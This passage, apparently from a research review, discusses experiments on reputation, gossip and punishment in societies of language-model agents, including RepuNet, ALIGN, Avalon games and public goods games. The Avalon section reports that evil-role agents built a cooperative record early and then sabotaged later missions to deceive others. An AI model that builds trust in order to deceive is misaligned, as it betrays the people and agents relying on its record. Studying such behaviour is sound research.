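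Each agent holds an opinion of every other agent, from −1 to 1, and adjusts it after seeing that agent behave well or badly. It then replaces the opinion with the average of its own and its neighbours' opinions, a rule known as DeGroot opinion dynamics. The neighbours change over time, and a broadcast radius sets how far away they can be. The possible settings range from agents sharing nothing to everyone's opinions counting equally.

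In a prisoner's dilemma, 15 agents formed new random groups of five in each round. They learned to defect when there were no reputations and to cooperate in about 95% of rounds when there were. The broadcast radius made little difference, perhaps because agents soon saw most of the others for themselves.

However, this is not good evidence for indirect reciprocity, because the program adds an agent's reputation directly to its reward. Defecting always earns 1 point more than cooperating in this game, while moving from the worst reputation to the best adds 2 points per round. Agents can therefore benefit from a good reputation even if nobody treats them better because of it. In ALIGN, by contrast, a reputation helps an agent only if other agents act on it.

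The radius mattered more in Harvest, a game in which ten agents move around a grid and collect apples. Apples grow back more slowly where few are left, and agents can temporarily remove one another from play. Agents collected about 50 apples each without reputations and more than 110 with them, even when they shared no opinions, so most of the gain came from rewarding reputation rather than from gossip. Sharing opinions with everyone produced the largest harvest, but also the most unequal one. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation became a target for the whole population and had little chance to recover. Sharing only with nearby agents kept most of the benefit without the added inequality.

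A language-model agent could face a similar risk in ALIGN, where one false report can influence every later partner. Zhu and colleagues call for safeguards against false gossip and unfair exclusion. They also say that putting the whole log in every prompt would not work in a large population, and suggest retrieving only the messages about the current partner. That would shorten prompts, but a donor that reads only about its partner can't tell whether the partner's accusers have lied about others, or whether the agents the partner refused to help had bad reputations.

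## Private reputations and the choice of partners

ALIGN's donors all read the same public log. In RepuNet, Ren and colleagues instead let agents rely on private opinions and drop partners they distrust, so a defector can lose its partners as well as their help.

### How RepuNet works

After each encounter, an agent judges its partner in words and with a score from −1 to 1. The prompt asks how trustworthy, helpful and competent the partner is, and tells the agent to spread a total weight of 1 over five grades, from very bad to very good. The prompt also includes any earlier opinion of the partner. The agent then updates its own reputation, meaning its impression of how others see it.

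The agent also decides whether to form or keep a link to the partner. A link means the agent is willing to meet the partner again. Links run in one direction, so A can remain willing to meet B after B has dropped its link to A.

If the agent chooses to gossip about its partner, it picks one listener. The listener summarises the gossip and rates its credibility, taking into account the gossiper's reputation and the amount of earlier gossip it found hard to believe. It then revises its opinion of the absent agent and may drop its link to that agent. Gossip can't create a link, because agents form links only with those they have met.

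The language model makes all of these judgements, so RepuNet has no fixed assessment rule. Whether a justified refusal counts against an agent depends on the model's assessment, and the partner that was refused judges it first. An agent can avoid this problem by dropping its link to a bad partner. It then does not have to defect against that partner, so there is no defection to report.

### Three scenarios

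Ren and colleagues gave 20 agents names and short descriptions. Ten are self-interested, such as Liam O'Connor, who maximises personal gains even at others' expense. The other ten, such as Aisha Ibrahim, look for outcomes that benefit everyone. The agents started without links, and all ran on GPT-4o Mini. Ren and colleagues ran each version of the experiment five times in three scenarios:

| Scenario | What agents decide |
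|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both agents choose at once. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A lone defector gets 5 and its partner nothing |
| Energy saving | Each agent decides whether to join a voluntary programme to reduce electricity use, and can reconsider after every five rounds of conversation |
| Investment | A trustee proposes how to share the returns. If the investor accepts, its investment doubles, and the trustee keeps to the agreement or breaks it |

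The energy scenario is based on a field experiment with people. It differs in structure from the other scenarios because joining benefits the whole community rather than the agent's current partner.

The comparison agents had a profile and a memory of past interactions. They could act and could form and drop links, but they did not judge one another or gossip.

### What judgements and gossip contributed

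Ren and colleagues removed the judgements, the gossip or both. The table gives the cooperation rate in the last five rounds. For the energy scenario, this is the share of agents that joined, and for the investment scenario, it is the share of investments that succeeded.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% (±4) | 85% (±3) | 98% (±2) |
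| No gossip | 90% (±4) | 81% (±4) | 96% (±1) |
| No reputations | 46% (±21) | 29% (±7) | 26% (±34) |
| Neither | 9% (±7) | 19% (±6) | 17% (±8) |

Ren and colleagues write that cooperation fell below 20% when they removed either the reputations or the whole system, but their table shows it falling that far only when they removed the whole system.

Judgements alone raised cooperation by 62 to 81 percentage points. Gossip alone raised it by 37 points in the prisoner's dilemma and by about 10 in the other two scenarios. Once agents had judgements, gossip added only 2 to 4 points, and each of those gains could be due to chance. Cooperation also had little room to rise further once agents had judgements.

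The investment result without reputations averaged 26% success but varied a lot between runs. If the margin of 34 points is a standard deviation, one of the five runs could have had about 86% success and the other four about 11%. Gossip alone may therefore have sustained cooperation occasionally.

Gossip may have added so little partly because it was mostly praise. Ren and colleagues used a program to classify its tone and found that about 90% of the gossip in the energy scenario was positive. Gossip affects links only when a listener drops one, and praise gives a listener no reason to do that. Praise could still improve a listener's opinion of an agent before they met. In the example Ren and colleagues quote, one agent praises another's attitude to the programme rather than anything it did, so a good reputation in this scenario may partly reflect what agents say.

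RepuNet changed what agents did as well as whom they met. With it, 85% of the agents (17 of 20) joined the energy programme, so at least seven of the ten self-interested agents must have joined. Without judgements or gossip, only about four agents joined, so most of the cooperative ones stayed out, although some of them were described as interested in signing up.

*A Reputation System for Large Language Model-based Multi-agent Systems* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result for two newer models, in an earlier version of the paper and in its later appendices. With RepuNet, cooperation was 95% on both Alibaba's Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without it, cooperation was 10% on Qwen3 Plus and 25% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

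### Storing events and forming judgements

The comparison agents remembered past interactions but cooperated little. In these scenarios, cooperation rose when agents used those memories to judge particular partners. Agents that heard gossip but formed no reputations also cooperated much less than agents that formed judgements.

That step may matter for several reasons. A judgement condenses many encounters into a sentence and a number, which may be easier to find and use than the events themselves. It also gives the agent an interpretation of an event, such as whether one defection shows that a partner is unreliable. Finally, RepuNet's prompts present helpfulness as something to value, and agents judge themselves as well as others by that standard. Repeatedly rating its own willingness to help might make a self-interested agent cooperate more, whatever it thinks of its partner. The component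 test removed judgements of partners and of oneself together, so it can't separate these effects.

Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, isolated the act of judging more cleanly. They gave two groups of agents the same history of a partner's behaviour. They prompted one group only to reason about the history before choosing a move. The other group first rated the partner from 1 to 7 on eight traits, such as trustworthiness and reliability, and gave evidence for each rating. All the agents ran on Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B model and played 50 rounds against a scripted partner.

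Abdurahman and colleagues then asked the agents whether their partner was cooperative. They scored the answers with F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses.

| Game | History only | History and ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, all partners | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, inconsistent partners | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Stag hunt, all partners | 0.52 | 0.81 |
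| Stag hunt, inconsistent partners | 0.34 | 0.80 |

In a stag hunt, players do best if they both choose the joint option, but a player that chooses it alone does worse than with the safe alternative. Agents given only the history earned 65% less than the best strategy in this game, while agents that wrote ratings earned 15% less. The inconsistent partners acted out of character 15% of the time, and the low scores for history alone suggest that the model had trouble discounting these exceptions.

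These results show that written ratings can help an agent understand its partner, but not that ratings make agents more cooperative, because the scripted partners acted with fixed probabilities and would not reward cooperation later.

The quality of the ratings mattered too. In Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify hidden enemies, agents running on GPT-4o Mini scored 25 without ratings, 30 with their own and 36 with ratings written by Qwen3-8B. Only the gain from Qwen3-8B's ratings was statistically significant. GPT-4o Mini's ratings were generic and mostly positive, so they did little to distinguish players. In coding tasks, where error messages make failures obvious, the two models' ratings were similar and helped about equally.

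RepuNet worked well with GPT-4o Mini despite this tendency towards praise. One explanation is that a defection in the prisoner's dilemma or a broken agreement is as obvious as an error message, so even a lenient model will detect it.

### Repeat meetings and partner choice

Without gossip, RepuNet's agents based their judgements on their own encounters and cooperated 81% to 96% of the time. They had little or no information about how partners had treated others, except perhaps from conversations in the energy scenario. Most of RepuNet's effect therefore does not require indirect reciprocity and could come from direct reciprocity, better choice of partners, or prompts that encourage agents to value cooperation.

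Agents had many chances to reward or punish the same partner. In the earlier version, Ren and colleagues ran the investment scenario for 100 rounds. If pairing were entirely random and everyone played every round, any two of the 20 agents would meet about five times. But the program paired agents at random only half the time and by reputation the other half, so agents with good reputations could meet favoured partners more often.

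This may also explain why private opinions did not undermine cooperation, even though they can in the theory. An agent that judges a partner only by how the partner treated it does not need anyone else's opinion.

Choosing partners also changes the incentives. An agent that drops its link to a defector avoids further losses without facing the scoring dilemma, and defectors risk isolation. In the network maps from Ren and colleagues, cooperative agents cluster together while those with bad reputations lose their links.

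The component test cannot measure how much the choice of partners contributed, because agents could form and drop links in every version. Links alone did not sustain cooperation. Without RepuNet, agents in the energy scenario linked to one another indiscriminately, while in the investment scenario their network formed and then collapsed. But no version had agents judge partners they could not choose, so the test cannot separate the benefit of judging partners from the benefit of avoiding some of them.

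*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) studied partner choice without stored reputations. Eight agents started with $1 each and played 16 rounds. To cooperate, an agent paid 5 cents per neighbour, and each neighbour received 10 cents. Each agent made one decision for all its neighbours, so a cooperator could stop helping a defector only by dropping the link, which saved the cooperator 5 cents a round. Agents could also link to a stranger after seeing its last action. This is a simple form of indirect reciprocity, because the stranger's earlier help went to others.

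The outcome depended heavily on the model. When all agents in a group used the same model, Mistral agents always cooperated. Phi3 agents cooperated 32% to 43% of the time, and Gemma3 agents' rate ranged from 19% to 76% depending on the starting network. Cooperative groups tended to gain links, while Gemma3 groups lost them. Partner choice therefore does not guarantee cooperation, but Fardnia and colleagues did not test groups with fixed links, so their results don't show how much it helped.

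The effect of repeat meetings also seems to vary by model. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated much more with a fixed partner than when partners changed. Most of the open models either cooperated at high rates in both cases or did so more when partners changed. Tewolde and colleagues, by contrast, found much more cooperation between fixed partners than with reputation records. Results from other models therefore can't reliably show how much of RepuNet's cooperation came from repeat meetings.

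RepuNet would test indirect reciprocity more directly if it paired only strangers and gave agents no choice of partner. An agent's own judgements would then be useful only to those it gossiped with, so a good reputation could bring benefits only through gossip.

### Reputations in repeated games of Avalon

Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, studied written judgements in The Resistance: Avalon, a game in which players' sides are secret. In the five-player version, three players are good and two are evil, and the evil players know each other. In each round, a leader proposes a team of two or three for a mission, and everyone discusses the proposal and votes on it. Evil players on the team can secretly sabotage the mission. The good side needs three successful missions to win, and the evil side needs three failures. One good player, Merlin, knows who is evil but must hide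 it, because the evil side can still win at the end by identifying Merlin.

The agents all ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. After each game, the program revealed every player's role, and each agent wrote a short assessment of itself and an observation about every other player. In later games, each agent's prompt included its last three self-assessments and all its observations so far. The agents got new random roles in every game but kept the same names.

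Ellawela collected 188 games. In the main series, the same five agents played 50 games with memory. Another 120 games had five to ten players, who had memory in half of the games. In the remaining 18, Ellawela varied how much the model reasoned before answering.

In the main series, Ellawela found 105 references to past games in the agents' discussions. In game 23, for example, Eve suggested starting with Alice and Bob because they had tended to play conservatively. The agents evidently used their notes, or at least cited them, when arguing about whom to trust.

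To measure reputation, Ellawela counted positive words such as "trustworthy" and "reliable" in the notes from the first 20 games. Alice and Diana had the highest totals, 76 and 63, while Bob and Eve had the lowest, 42 and 29. Over the next 30 games, Alice and Diana together had 150 places on approved missions, 46% more than the 103 for Bob and Eve. Leaders can pick themselves, but the gap was still 38% when those picks were excluded.

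However, the notes describe roles as well as conduct. Agents called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good and never after games in which he was evil. The counts were 28 and 1 for Alice, and 16 and 1 for Eve. Players are evil in 40% of five-player games, so if the word were unrelated to roles, about 11 of Bob's 27 mentions should have followed games in which he was evil.

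Ellawela treats this as evidence that agents form separate pictures of each player as a friend and as an enemy. It may also be hindsight. An agent can describe the same cautious remark as subtle after learning that Bob was evil, or as straightforward after learning that he was good.

A player could therefore earn a good reputation partly by drawing good roles. But roles are random, so a player's past roles do not help predict the next one. In game 35, Bob warned the others that "anchoring off past games can be a trap" if a trusted player was now evil.

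The link between reputation and team places is uncertain for other reasons too. The evidence comes from four players in one series, and the comparison does not adjust for the roles they drew in the last 30 games. A player would be good in 18 of those games on average, but 15 or 21 would not be unusual, and good players may get more places because of how they behave in the current game. The names could also matter, since a model might tend to pick Alice regardless of her reputation. The five-player games without memory offer a partial check, because Alice and Diana should lose their advantage there if it came from their reputations.

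The evil team won 40 of the 60 games with memory and 48 of the 60 without. Memory may have helped the good players, who start with less information, but the difference could be due to chance.

An agent can also build a good record in order to deceive. At medium or high reasoning effort, evil players let early missions succeed before sabotaging later ones in 9 of 12 games, compared with 27 of 76 at low effort. Early cooperation can therefore be weak evidence of what an agent will do when more is at stake. However, these players were prompted to appear trustworthy, so the result does not show that they would deceive unprompted.

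Keeping the roles secret after each game would force agents to base their notes on conduct. Another approach is to keep the records but reassign the roles, as Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) did in *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* with six agents that answered questions together. Two agents received useful evidence and four received irrelevant passages. An algorithm, rather than the language model, recorded how well agents did after reading each peer's answers and chose whose answer they would read next.

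While the evidence stayed with the same two agents, saved records led the others to consult them more often. The share of choices of another agent with evidence rose by about 5 percentage points on Qwen3-32B and 4 on Gemma-4-31B, but the final answers did not measurably improve on either model. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-9B, Chu and colleagues moved the evidence to two agents that had lacked it. Records that mainly reflected who held the evidence should then have become misleading. The records' effect on answer scores was 1.4 points worse than when the roles stayed fixed, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 3.5 points worse to 0.7 points better, so it remains unclear whether outdated records did any harm.

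## Paying to punish

An agent that refuses to help a defector, or drops its link to one, saves the cost of helping. Costly punishment means paying to reduce another agent's holdings. For example, a donor that spends 5 units to reduce a defector's holdings by 10 ends up 5 units poorer than if it had only refused to help.

Punishment can still be useful where refusal is too weak or too blunt. Refusal denies an agent a gift but cannot take away what it already has. In a public goods game, where players pay into a pool and share the proceeds equally, a player that stops contributing hurts every member, while punishment can single out the free rider.

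Everyone benefits from punishment, but only the punisher pays for it. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this a second-order dilemma in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. In their public goods game, seven members have 20 tokens each, and the pool is multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. A member that contributes its 20 tokens gets back only 4.6 from that contribution, so it gains 15.4 by free riding. A punisher pays 1 token to remove 3, so wiping out that gain takes 6 tokens. If this persuades the free rider to contribute in one later round, each of the other six members gains 4.6 tokens. A member that paid for all the punishment ends up 1.4 tokens worse off, while the five that paid nothing keep the full 4.6.

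Second-order free riding, in which an agent cooperates but doesn't punish defectors, is easier to prevent when agents punish by refusing to help. The free rider then pays to help defectors, so it earns less than a discriminator, which refuses them, provided others accept that refusal as justified. When agents must pay to punish, the free rider saves money by not punishing.

### Punishment in the donor game

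Vallinder and Hughes repeated their donor game but also let donors spend x units to take 2x from the recipient. The prompt included the warning, "Bear in mind that others may punish you too." They again ran each model five times for ten generations.

| Model | Encounters with punishment | Approximate number of punishments | Average holdings, compared with no punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | 4 | Higher |
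| GPT-4o | 1.65% | 119 | Slightly higher |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | 1,029 | Much lower |

The punishment counts are correct only if the percentages cover all 7,200 encounters in each model's five runs. Vallinder and Hughes call Claude's increase substantial in one place but elsewhere write that punishment "appears to somewhat increase" holdings. More of Claude's runs improved over the generations with punishment than without it, but they still varied widely.

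Holdings are a poor measure of cooperation in this version. Every unit spent on punishment removes three from the total, one from the punisher and two from the recipient, and later gifts can no longer multiply those units. Gemini's holdings could therefore have fallen even if its donors were as generous as before. The share that donors gave would be a better measure.

Survival by rank also gives agents a reason to punish generous partners. A donor that gives away one unit loses 1.18 units relative to its average rival, but one that spends a unit on punishment loses only 0.82, because the punishment makes one of its rivals poorer. The punishing donor also gains one unit relative to its target. If the two are competing for the last surviving place, punishing can help the donor survive however well the target has behaved. Vallinder and Hughes conclude that Gemini's agents punished too much,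 but they report how often agents punished and not whom they punished, so it is unclear whether Gemini's agents were enforcing a norm or attacking rivals.

### How a rarely used option could raise cooperation

Four punishments in fifty generations can hardly have changed Claude's results directly, and at least one of the five runs must have had none. An early punishment could have eliminated a stingy agent before others learned its strategy, but this could explain a change in only a few runs.

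The threat of punishment may have mattered more, since an effective threat need not be carried out. However, the threat was not very credible, because punishers give up some of their own resources and are not supposed to meet their targets again. The trace, as Vallinder and Hughes describe it, lists only gifts, so later donors could not reward an agent for having punished someone. Agents also get no notice in the printed prompts that someone has punished them. Agents that reasoned purely from self-interest would not expect others to punish, although a model might still take the threat seriously.

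The wording alone could also have had an effect, because a sentence about punishment may lead a model to consider how others will judge its gifts, even if it does not expect anyone to punish it. Models can react strongly to much smaller changes in a prompt. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that listing two actions in the opposite order reduced cooperation by 58 percentage points in Alibaba's Qwen3-14B.

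Bin Tareaf also tested punishment in a public goods game. Qwen3-14B and the smaller Qwen3-8B never used it, and their contributions did not change when it was available. Qwen3-8B was already contributing everything, but Qwen3-14B was contributing only half, so its result shows that neither the threat of punishment nor the wording affected it. But Qwen3-14B may be a poor guide to Claude's behavior, because it contributed the same amount in the first and last rounds whether or not punishment was available.

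Chance is another plausible explanation. Three of Claude's five runs without punishment developed high cooperation. Suppose all five runs with punishment did too, making eight successes in ten. If the option to punish had no effect, all five punishment runs would be among those eight 22% of the time. If only four of them succeeded, a difference at least that large in favor of punishment would occur by chance half the time. One extra success can also raise the average holding a lot.

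Four versions of the experiment would separate these explanations:

| Version | Prompt mentions punishment | Agents have reason to expect it | Punishment takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | No | No | No |
| Prompt states that this game does not allow punishment | Yes | No | No |
| Prompt offers punishment, but the program ignores it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Working punishment | Yes | Yes | Yes |

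The wording is responsible if giving rises as soon as the prompt mentions punishment, and the threat is responsible if giving rises only when agents have reason to expect punishment. The experiment would need many more runs, about 80 of each version, to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in successful runs from 60% to 80%. At the $10.21 per run that Vallinder and Hughes paid for Claude, each version would cost about $820.

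### Whether agents will pay

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, told their agents when to punish. Eight agents running on Meta's Llama 3 70B ate in two groups of four and split each group's bill equally. An agent cooperated by ordering a budget meal and defected by ordering a premium one. Each agent started with one of four strategies from a 1992 mathematical model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson:

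| Strategy | Orders | Punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-going cooperator | Budget | Nobody |
| Cooperator-punisher | Budget | Defectors |
| Moralist | Budget | Defectors and agents that fail to punish |
| Reluctant cooperator | Premium until punished, then budget | Nobody |

Moralists address the second-order dilemma by making it costly not to punish. After each meal, agents could copy the strategy of a randomly chosen agent. If A compares itself with B, and their payoffs are π_A and π_B, the probability that A copies B is

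1/(1 + e^−(π_B − π_A)).

Suppose B has punished A once and their payoffs are otherwise equal. If punishing lowers B's payoff by 1 and A's by 3, B is 2 ahead, and A copies B with a probability of 88%. If it lowers A's payoff by 6 instead, B is 5 ahead and the probability is 99%.

Warnakulasuriya and colleagues ran six simulations of ten meals each, combining two starting mixes of strategies with three settings for the penalty. With a penalty of 3 or 6, moralists and cooperator-punishers displaced the reluctant cooperators in all four simulations. When the prompt left the costs to the model, reluctant cooperators took over in both simulations. Some agents may still have cooperated, because a reluctant cooperator orders budget meals once someone has punished it.

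The agents followed their strategies without error, which shows that the model can carry out instructions to punish, but not that it would choose to. The copying formula also explains much of how the strategies spread. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues ran only one simulation per setting and call the results preliminary.

In an experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, each choosing every round between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. Members of the sanctioning group could spend up to 20 extra tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent gave another member 1 token as a reward or took away 3 as punishment. The table compares some of the models with people in an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues.

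| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93%, in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

All nine models and settings tested used rewards more than punishment, whereas people did the opposite. A reward moves a token from one member to another, so it does not change the group's total. Each token spent on punishment reduces that total by four, counting the token spent. Without punishment, agents would average 40 tokens per round plus 0.6 for every token they contributed. For Llama, this comes to 51.2, but its agents earned only 46.8. Under the payoff rules, punishment must account for the 4.4-token difference, which means that agents spent an average of about 1.1 tokens each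 per round on punishment. GPT-4o's agents contributed five fewer tokens than Llama's but earned 48.1, because they almost never punished.

These results do not show that sanctions increased contributions, because every version offered the sanctioning group, and the models that joined it might have contributed just as much without sanctions.

### Punishing the wrong agents

Punishment works as a deterrent only if it falls mainly on those who contribute little. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested this with six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The same four agents played ten rounds of a public goods game, each receiving 20 tokens per round. In one version, they could then punish one another anonymously, paying 1 token to remove 3. The last column of the table shows the change in punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed, so a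 positive number means that generous agents received more punishment.

| Model size (parameters) | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, with punishment | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 |
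| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 |

Punishment reduced the models' final contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, but raised contributions by about 12 tokens in the human experiments Teo uses for comparison. Three of the six models punished generous agents more than low contributors. Only the largest model clearly targeted low contributors, but its contributions did not rise.

People sometimes punish cooperators in revenge. Teo found little sign of this in the models, since the punishment an agent received was almost unrelated to how much it punished others in the next round. Teo argues that the models targeted generous agents from the start. That fits the 1.5-billion and 14-billion models, but the 7-billion model punished low contributors more in the first round. The prompt listed each agent's contribution beside its name, so a simpler possibility is that some models tended to assign larger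 punishments to agents with larger numbers.

Teo also replaced "punishment" with "deduction", "fee" or "points". No label consistently led to higher contributions, so the negative word probably did not cause the lower contributions. Teo attributes them to the cost of the sanctions, but all four versions had the same cost, so the comparison cannot confirm this.

The direction of punishment is less certain than its lack of benefit. It varied with model size and wording, and Teo recommends repeating the test. The program also recorded a zero whenever it could not read an agent's answer, so some attempts to punish may be missing from the data.

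Bin Tareaf's results from other models support the finding that punishment can backfire. It significantly lowered final contributions in four of nine models, by as much as 53% of the endowment. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment, although falling contributions may also have led the models to punish more.

Punishment can cancel the gains from higher contributions. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, let four different models exchange one-word messages in a public goods game with punishment. Contributions rose from 48% to 71%, but average payoffs fell from 184 to 128 tokens. Higher contributions always increase the group's total in this game, so the loss must have come from extra punishment. The experiment had no version without punishment, so it cannot show whether punishment helped to raise contributions.

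### What punishers could see

Punishment depends on reputation only if punishers know how their targets behaved in earlier encounters. The experiments differed in how much of this information they provided:

| Experiment | Information about earlier conduct |
|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | The target's last gift and up to two gifts by earlier partners |
| Warnakulasuriya and colleagues | A history of meal orders |
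| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Five rounds of everyone's actions, with new identifiers each round |
| Teo | None in the punishment prompt, which shows only the current round |

Teo's agents had no records to read when they punished, so they could not have misread bad ones. The agents in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment could see how cooperative the population had been but could not link a past action to a particular member. Both experiments therefore test how agents respond to current contributions rather than to individual reputations.

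The agents in Warnakulasuriya and colleagues' study could have based reputations on the order history. But the same four agents ate together each time, so a punisher could be responding to how the target had treated the punisher's own group. The assigned strategies also determined whom to punish, so the agents had little room to judge the record themselves.

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave punishers more useful information. Their agents harvested a shared resource and could pay to punish others after reading a summary of a few agents' recent actions and results. In simulations with simple programmed agents, cooperation collapsed soon after the researchers disabled punishment in round 15. They did not repeat that test with language models, so it is unclear whether punishment based on those summaries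 helped the models cooperate.

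## Separating the effect of the record from that of the model

To find out how much cooperation a record produces, an experimenter has to run the same model with and without it, changing nothing else. Repeating this with several models shows how much depends on the model. If C(m, 1) is the cooperation rate of model m with the record and C(m, 0) is its rate without, the record's effect for that model is

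C(m, 1) − C(m, 0).

The model's effect is how much the models differ under the same condition, such as the gap between the highest and lowest rates when all of them have the record. That gap may be quite different when none of them has it.

The two effects interact because a record changes nothing unless the model responds to it. A model can respond by treating partners with good and bad records differently, or by acting differently when others will learn what it did. If a model always helps or always refuses, the record has no effect, however informative it is.

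Small differences between models can also grow in a population. Suppose that a record contains only a partner's last action, and that a model helps with probability g if the partner helped and probability d if the partner refused. The cooperation rate x settles where x = gx + d(1 − x), or

x = d/(1 − g + d).

If g is 95% and d is 5%, agents help half the time. If g is 99% and d is still 5%, they help 83% of the time. A difference of 4 percentage points in how often two models help good partners can therefore produce a 33-point difference in cooperation.

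### ALIGN model by model

Zhu and colleagues made the comparison within each of eight models. The table gives cooperation rates in their endless donation game, with standard errors over five runs. The last column gives the record's effect in the two-way version.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip | Record's effect | Effect in the two-way game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat version | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.94 ± 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
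| GPT-4o Mini | 0.36 ± 0.08 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.08 ± 0.03 | 0.60 ± 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.73 ± 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning version | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.69 ± 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| o4-mini | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
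| Average | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

In the donation game, the record's average effect was about twice the model's effect. The gap between the most and least cooperative models was 0.36 without gossip and 0.40 with it. All eight models cooperated more with gossip. If gossip made no difference, all eight would move in the same direction less than 1% of the time.

The record's effect also depended on the model, ranging from 0.52 to 1.00. The models' ranking by cooperation changed too, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite second highest without gossip and lowest with it. The effect on GPT-4o Mini looks small mainly because that model already helped in 36% of decisions without gossip, so its rate could have risen by at most 0.64.

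The record's effect on the same model also varies between games. Both games have the same cost and benefit, but the effect on LLaMA 4 Maverick dropped from 0.94 to 0.17 in the two-way game. The effect on GPT-4o Mini almost disappeared in that game because the model helped 91% of the time even without gossip.

The size of the effect is very uncertain for some models. Gemini's standard error of 0.22 suggests that almost everyone helped in some runs and almost no one in others. A 95% confidence interval for its gain would include zero. Qwen3-235B's standard error of 0.24 may come from fewer than five runs, because five runs averaging 0.69 can have a standard error of at most about 0.20.

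With gossip, the model's effect also combines two abilities, reading reports and writing them. Each population read a log that copies of the same model had written, so low cooperation could result from reading reports badly or from writing misleading ones. Giving one model's log to another model would separate the two.

### Why CoopEval found a smaller effect

CoopEval found a much smaller average gain, from 0.07 with no mechanism to 0.32 with own-history records. Part of the difference comes from the choice of games. CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma has the same structure as ALIGN's two-way game, and the record's effect there was 0.31, compared with 0.53 in ALIGN. In games about trusting someone with money, CoopEval found the larger effect. Records raised the share of its investors who invested by 0.58, while gossip raised the share of holdings that ALIGN's investors sent by only 0.19.

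Agents also gained less from a good reputation in CoopEval. In its prisoner's dilemma, a partner's refusal lowers an agent's payoff by 2 points, a defection drops off the record after three rounds, and each round has a 20% chance of being the last. In ALIGN's two-way game, a refusal lowers the payoff by 5 points, reports stay in the log for the whole game, and agents value the next round at 99% of the current one.

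Mixing models can reduce cooperation further. The model above, which helps 99% of partners with good records and 5% of those with bad ones, helps 83% of the time among copies of itself. If half the population always refuses, its rate falls to 9%, because refusing those agents gives it a bad record too, and other copies then refuse it. The model responds to records the same way in both populations. CoopEval's populations contained six models, so its results can't show how much each model would have cooperated among its own copies.

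The prompts also differed. ALIGN's prompts encouraged agents to think about long-term payoffs and warned them of a report, while CoopEval's just told agents to maximise their points.

Finally, ALIGN's record consisted of judgements in words, while CoopEval's listed past moves. The record's form can matter a lot. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with signals that had no agreed meaning, the differences between models became much larger, with cooperation ranging from 3% for Kimi-K2 to 99% for GPT-4o Mini.

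Neither experiment varied all of these features one at a time, so their results cannot show how much of the gap each feature explains.

### What the generational experiment leaves open

Vallinder and Hughes ran no condition without a record of earlier gifts. Even in the extra runs in their supplement, donors could see at least one earlier gift after the first round. The first round cannot replace such a condition, because donors already know that later partners will see what they gave.

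The differences between Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o are therefore model effects under one condition, and they don't measure the size of the record's effect. Claude's agents might have become just as generous without a trace, for example because newcomers kept making their strategies kinder. The gap between the three models would then be the same, even though the record had contributed nothing. The comparison between one-step and three-step traces measures only the effect of the extra steps.

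A version without the trace would have to omit it from the donor's prompt and its description from the prompt that asks for a strategy. It should also hide the recipient's holdings, which give donors some information about past conduct. At the prices Vallinder and Hughes paid, five such runs on each model would cost about $86.

The test of RepuNet's components has the opposite gap. It removed the reputations, but in only one model.

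### Whether the prompt itself invites cooperation

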